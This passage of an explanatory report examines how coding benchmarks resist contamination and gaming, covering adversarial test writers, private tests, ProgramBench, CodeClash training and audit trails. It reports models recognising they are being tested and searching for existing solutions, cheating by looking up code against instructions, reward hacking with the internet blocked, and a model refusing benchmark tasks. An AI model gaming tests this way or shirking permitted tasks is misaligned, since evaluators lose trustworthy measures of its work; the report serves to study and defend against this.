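To keep the task hard, a second model writes ordinary solutions to the same problem. The system looks for one that passes the new test but fails a set of human-written tests, and uses it as the next faulty program. The mistakes stay realistic because the second model doesn't learn and the system only filters its output. However, with up to ten tries per problem, the system found a suitable program only 17% of the time.

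The researchers tested the result on 911 faulty programs:

| Test writer | Expected output is correct | Expected output is correct and the test exposes the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen, trained on fixed examples | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on fixed bugs | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on changing bugs (ATGen) | 74.4% | 37.0% |

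Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Changing the bugs added three points, or 27 programs, which is within the margin of error if the two results are independent. A smaller model also improved slightly, so the effect is probably real but small.

About a quarter of ATGen's tests still had the wrong expected output. If a correct program had to pass ten such tests, and their errors were independent, its chance would be

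0.744¹⁰ ≈ 5%.

A developer who uses these tests as a reward therefore has to reward the share of tests passed, which brings back the problems of partial credit. Li and colleagues trained a small code model this way, and it did better than models trained on tests from two weaker test writers. They didn't compare it with a model trained on human-written tests.

Better training may not easily fix the wrong expected outputs, because the inputs most likely to expose a bug are unusual cases, whose correct outputs are also the hardest to work out. Rewarding inputs for exposing bugs, whether or not the expected output was right, raised the share that did so to 62.6%, from 47.5% under a stricter reward. But the share of expected outputs that were correct fell from 67.7% to 44.7%, and the share of usable tests stayed at about 30%.

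A critic can also miss the same errors that the code model makes. In *RLAC*'s biography experiments, the generator and the critic started as copies of the same model. If a code model mishandles time zones, for example, and the critic never tests for them, the faulty program will pass every round.

### Private tests

Keeping the tasks secret protects a benchmark from the most direct form of contamination. But developers can still use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and running the benchmark through an AI company's interface reveals the tasks to that company.

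The greater drawback of hidden tasks is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set because it could read them. Many of the hidden tasks probably have the same flaws, but only Scale AI can find out which.

Companies also report scores on benchmarks that nobody else can run. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing its contents or testing other companies' models. Readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point improvement is larger than chance would explain, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.6 points with 500 tasks but only 1.8 with 5,000.

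A private benchmark makes more sense when its owner also needs the results. Superconductor builds benchmarks from a customer's merged pull requests and gives the agents a description of each change without the original solution. The results may not apply to another company, but the customer can inspect every task and knows what good work looks like in its own code.

Keeping tests secret also doesn't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, looked for signs of this, such as a mention of hidden tests, in attempts at 50 tasks. These signs appeared in 49% of Claude Fable 5's attempts, 17% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 2% of GPT-5.5's. In one attempt, Fable 5 guessed that the task matched a change in a public project and checked whether it could go online to read the change.

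These signs often came before a search for an existing solution. The benchmark's makers responded by limiting internet access to a list of approved sites. They also based the main ranking on the 88 of 100 tasks where no agent had successfully cheated.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Experts can also write new tasks, as they did for LBPP and DeepSWE, but the descriptions may still be incomplete. CodeClash tried to avoid this problem by letting the model consult a working program.

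*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) has 200 tasks. In each, an agent gets a finished program and its user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The agent can run the original any number of times, but it can't read the original's code or use the internet. It chooses the programming language and the design.

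Another agent wrote the hidden tests by studying the original program and its source code, trying many inputs, and recording the results. The researchers then removed tests that the original program didn't pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. A typical task has 770 tests.

This design removes one cause of unfair failures. The tests check only what the program does, so they can't require a particular function name. If the agent is unsure how the program should handle an empty file, it can run the original on one.

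When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced the first complete solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 solved the task at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python.

The original programs are public, so the models may remember some of their source code. To make copying harder, the researchers reran the benchmark and required models to use a different programming language from the original program's. Scores fell for two Claude Opus models, rose by 4.2% for each of three GPT models and barely changed for the rest. Word-for-word copying therefore can't explain much of most models' results. The Opus models may have relied on memory, or they may be weaker in the required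 languages.

Looking up the code is a more obvious danger. With internet access, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated on 36% of tasks despite instructions not to, according to a majority vote of nine model judges. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models tested, so Yang and colleagues blocked the internet instead of relying on detection. Ehrenberg notes that the team has since reported reward hacking even with the internet blocked.

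### Is ProgramBench fair?

The blog post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some tests cover behaviour an agent has no reasonable way to discover. Its example is seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. The tests use two seqtk commands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. One of them is kfreq, which an agent could run only if it guessed the name.

Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and reported no tests of undocumented commands. If the blog post is right about seqtk, that audit missed at least one case. One case says little about how common the problem is, but even rare mistakes matter when a model has to pass every test. If one test in a thousand were unfair, the chance that a task with 770 tests had none would be

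0.999⁷⁷⁰ ≈ 46%,

assuming the unfair tests were scattered at random. More than half the tasks would then be impossible to complete without luck or prior knowledge of the program. A model that remembered the source code would have an advantage, just as it did with the over-strict tests in SWE-bench.

The post suggests giving important tests more weight and checking whether other software still works with the rebuilt program. A reader's comment proposes a more adversarial test, in which a fixed language model with access to the original and rebuilt programs searches for an input on which they behave differently. The rebuilt program passes if the search fails. This would suit ProgramBench because the original program supplies the right output for any input, so the tester wouldn't have to predict it. ATGen often got those predictions wrong. However, models could still be trained to beat a fixed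 tester.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 new tasks of the same kind with more checks. Five models generate the tests in up to 15 separate attempts, and Vetto then removes duplicates so that a program doesn't earn credit several times for the same behaviour. Before release, agents try to cheat on each task, and people make the final decision on whether to accept it.

### New benchmarks become training targets

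Vetto also recommends such tasks for reinforcement learning, because hundreds of tests per program provide a detailed reward. Yang and colleagues had already noted that their method for building the benchmark could produce training data. By July 2026, two months after ProgramBench's release, *SpecFirst* (2026) had tested a method for such tasks on the full benchmark. The method works out the program's behaviour in a separate step.

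An agent that learns to investigate a program before rewriting it has learned something useful, and none of this is overfitting in itself. But developers may again overfit by choosing methods, settings and training data based on scores on the same 200 programs.

CodeClash has also been used for training. Zhang (2026), in *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, trained an open Qwen model to play BattleSnake, one of the benchmark's six games. Before this training, the model often broke its own program and rarely looked at the results of earlier rounds.

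Training a Qwen model to imitate recorded play by Gemini 2.5 Pro or another Qwen model often led to invalid programs. Zhang had more success with up to 430 recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each step, Claude rewrote its reasoning as a short note on what the last result showed, the purpose of the next step and the action it would take. Zhang trained the Qwen model on these notes and the original commands.

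In 15-round tournaments, leaving out rounds spoiled by invalid programs, the trained model:

- won nine rounds, lost three and tied one against the original model;
- won all 12 against Qwen3 Coder Plus, the model that came last in CodeClash;
- lost all 15 against Claude 4.5.

The 9–3 result against the original model is weak evidence on its own, since two equal players would produce a split at least that lopsided about 15% of the time. The rounds also aren't independent, because each player keeps building on the same program. The 12–0 result is more convincing, although both matches involved only one tournament.

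The model also spent more of its actions checking the results of earlier rounds (up from 1% to 22%) and testing its own code (up from 5% to 11%). Unlike knowing how to steer a snake, these habits could help in other games and in ordinary programming.

Zhang trained and tested the model only on BattleSnake. A higher score is evidence of better BattleSnake play, but it doesn't show whether the model mainly learned that game or more general skills. Running the model in the other five games without more training would help answer this, and testing it on new repository tasks would show whether the gains extend beyond games.

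### An audit trail for every score

Since every popular benchmark attracts this kind of pressure, Ganhotra proposes a rule for reporting scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The record published with a score would cover:

- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed;
- which names or other details the tests require without stating them;
- what the evaluator did to limit leaks;
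- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro don't meet this standard, because OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task.

*Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* makes a similar proposal and adds that leaderboards should report the exact system tested and the resources it used. It can be hard to establish which system was tested. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a less capable model was answering them. On ProgramBench, the rate at which another model stepped in was 100%, so a score listed under Fable 5's name would have been weak evidence of Fable 5's own performance.

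Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how an evaluator can report results when a model refuses tasks. The company let two older Claude models take over when Fable 5.1 refused a task, then published a second set of scores that counted those tasks as failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents solve from the command line, the score fell from 85.0% to 79.0%. On SRE Bench, where the older models had helped with 74% of the tasks, it fell from 22.9% to 10.7%. Publishing both scores lets readers choose between the performance of the combined system and that of Fable 5.1 alone.

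The record should also include how many model versions a company tried. Without that number, readers can't account for the kind of private testing that Singh and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena.

Parts of the proposal already exist. Terminal-Bench now requires submissions to its 2.0 leaderboard to include a full log of every passing attempt. It gives a score of zero to any attempt that finds the solution online and removes submissions that cheat deliberately. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ProgramBench* page lists the result for each task and model, so outsiders can check where a score came from.

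One good reason to doubt how much an audit trail would achieve is that it can speed up contamination. A log of a passing attempt contains a working solution, and the next model can learn exactly what to write from a list of the tests' unstated requirements. An evaluator could share these details only with independent auditors until the benchmark is retired, but then the public would have to trust the auditors.

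Audits also take a lot of work. If each of OpenAI's five engineers reviewed all 286 flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks, they did 1,430 reviews for one benchmark, which a small academic team could rarely manage. Requiring audits that only large companies can carry out might leave those companies in control of which benchmarks count.

A company that writes its own audit trail can leave out whatever makes it look bad, and many readers will look only at the headline number. Required logs are harder to dismiss than written assurances because other people can check them.

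Scores on a subset that excludes tasks where agents cheated can also mislead. For example, removing the 12 such tasks from Senior SWE-Bench may make the benchmark easier or harder. Evaluators should therefore compare models on the same remaining tasks, and not treat the difference between the full and filtered scores as the points gained by cheating.

### How the approaches compare

The table includes the methods from earlier sections. These methods block different routes to a misleading score, so an evaluator can combine several of them, for example by running new tasks in a closed environment and publishing the logs after retiring the benchmark.

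| Approach | What it blocks | Main cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic or test writer that keeps learning | Gaming a fixed training reward | Running a second model, plus a reliable way to check its tests | Wrong tests become wrong rewards, and both models may miss the same errors |
| Private test set | Training on published tasks and answers | Outsiders can't find faulty tasks or check scores | Developers can still select on the score, and tasks leak through use |
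| Tasks written by experts | Recalling or looking up a published fix | Skilled labour | Descriptions can be incomplete, and published tasks soon become training data |
| Rebuilding a program (ProgramBench) | Tests that demand one particular implementation | Long runs: about $5,400 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 200 tasks | Some tested behaviour may be undiscoverable, and the original code is public |
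| Competition between models (CodeClash) | Memorising a fixed answer, and scores that reach a ceiling | Many matches per pair of models | Developers can train for a particular game |
| Problems newer than the model | Contamination | A constant supply of new problems | Samples are small, and the problems soon stop being new |
| Meaning-preserving rewrites | Recall triggered by familiar names and wording | Checking that each task still works | The rewrite can make the task harder |
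| Strengthened tests | Wrong programs that pass | Manual review of the new tests | New tests can reject correct alternatives |
| Closed environment | Looking up the fix during the test | Models lose access to useful documentation | Doesn't stop recall from training or code written to fit visible tests |
| Audit trail | Undisclosed flaws, leaks and selection | Reviewing tasks and publishing records | Doesn't correct the score, and published logs can leak solutions |
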